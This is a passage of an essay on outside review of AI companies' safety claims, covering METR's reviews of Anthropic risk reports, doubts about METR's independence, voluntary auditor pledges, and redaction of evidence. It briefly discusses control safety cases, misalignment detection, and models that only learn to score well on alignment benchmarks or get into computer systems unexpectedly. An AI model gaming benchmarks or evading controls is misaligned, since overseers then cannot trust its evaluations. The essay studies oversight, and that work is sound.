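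In October, Jurkovic and colleagues gave METR's overall judgment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes an *inability* safety case, which relies on what a model can't do, from a *control* safety case, which relies on measures to contain a capable model. METR's review accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely on grounds of inability, so the words "low risk" in the review are not praise for the safeguards. An inability argument also gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

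A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A summary that reported only the low risk would leave out this possible failure of the company's warning system.

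Outside review can also change the report being reviewed. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of an earlier Anthropic report, published both its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Evaluators who work inside AI companies lack the legal authority of the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, although Amodei had compared the two.

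These are good objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic. METR's access has also improved since Gyges wrote. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This answers part of the complaint about independence, but METR still can't stop a release.

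### Auditors without a standard

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls, including ones that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

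The companies will thus hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. There is some reason for this order, since auditors need time to prepare and might help improve the standards. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, whereas the Missile Defense Agency can't choose who runs DOT&E.

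A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed, established rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this kind of audit. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark is safe or has only learned to do well on the benchmark. She proposes making the evidence itself public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

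Her point is strongest for misalignment. Even without a settled science, an auditor hired in December could already check much of a misuse claim, including whether the classifier runs on all traffic, whether the tested version matches the released one, and how long repairs have taken.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Reviewers can't do this work from a summary or from data the company has already processed, as the 1998 review of TRW's software showed. AI reviewers need the claim as it was before the test, complete attack logs that include the failures, the graders' disputed verdicts, the exact versions tested, and a list of incidents and of routes the safeguards don't cover. They also need to attack the system themselves, because the logs contain only attacks that earlier testers thought of.

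The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues fell well short of this, since its only source was Anthropic's internal report. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

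That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who worries that AI is already advancing too quickly, but it also suits a company with competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts would have been most useful for that kind of evidence, but they can't see it.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust, which they couldn't with the decoys in the 2017 GMD test. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

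To protect the public, a developer shouldn't publish a working jailbreak before fixing it, and the Pentagon shouldn't publish how its kill vehicle recognizes a warhead. Reviewers can see such details under a confidentiality agreement or a security clearance. It is much harder to justify hiding the number of attempts, the version tested, the attackers' budget, the attacks left out of the test or who paid for it. Those facts give an attacker little help, and outsiders need them to recognize a scripted test. Even information an opponent could use can be disclosed privately. In 1984, for example, the Army could have told Congress in a closed session that it had heated the target, without revealing this to the Soviet Union.
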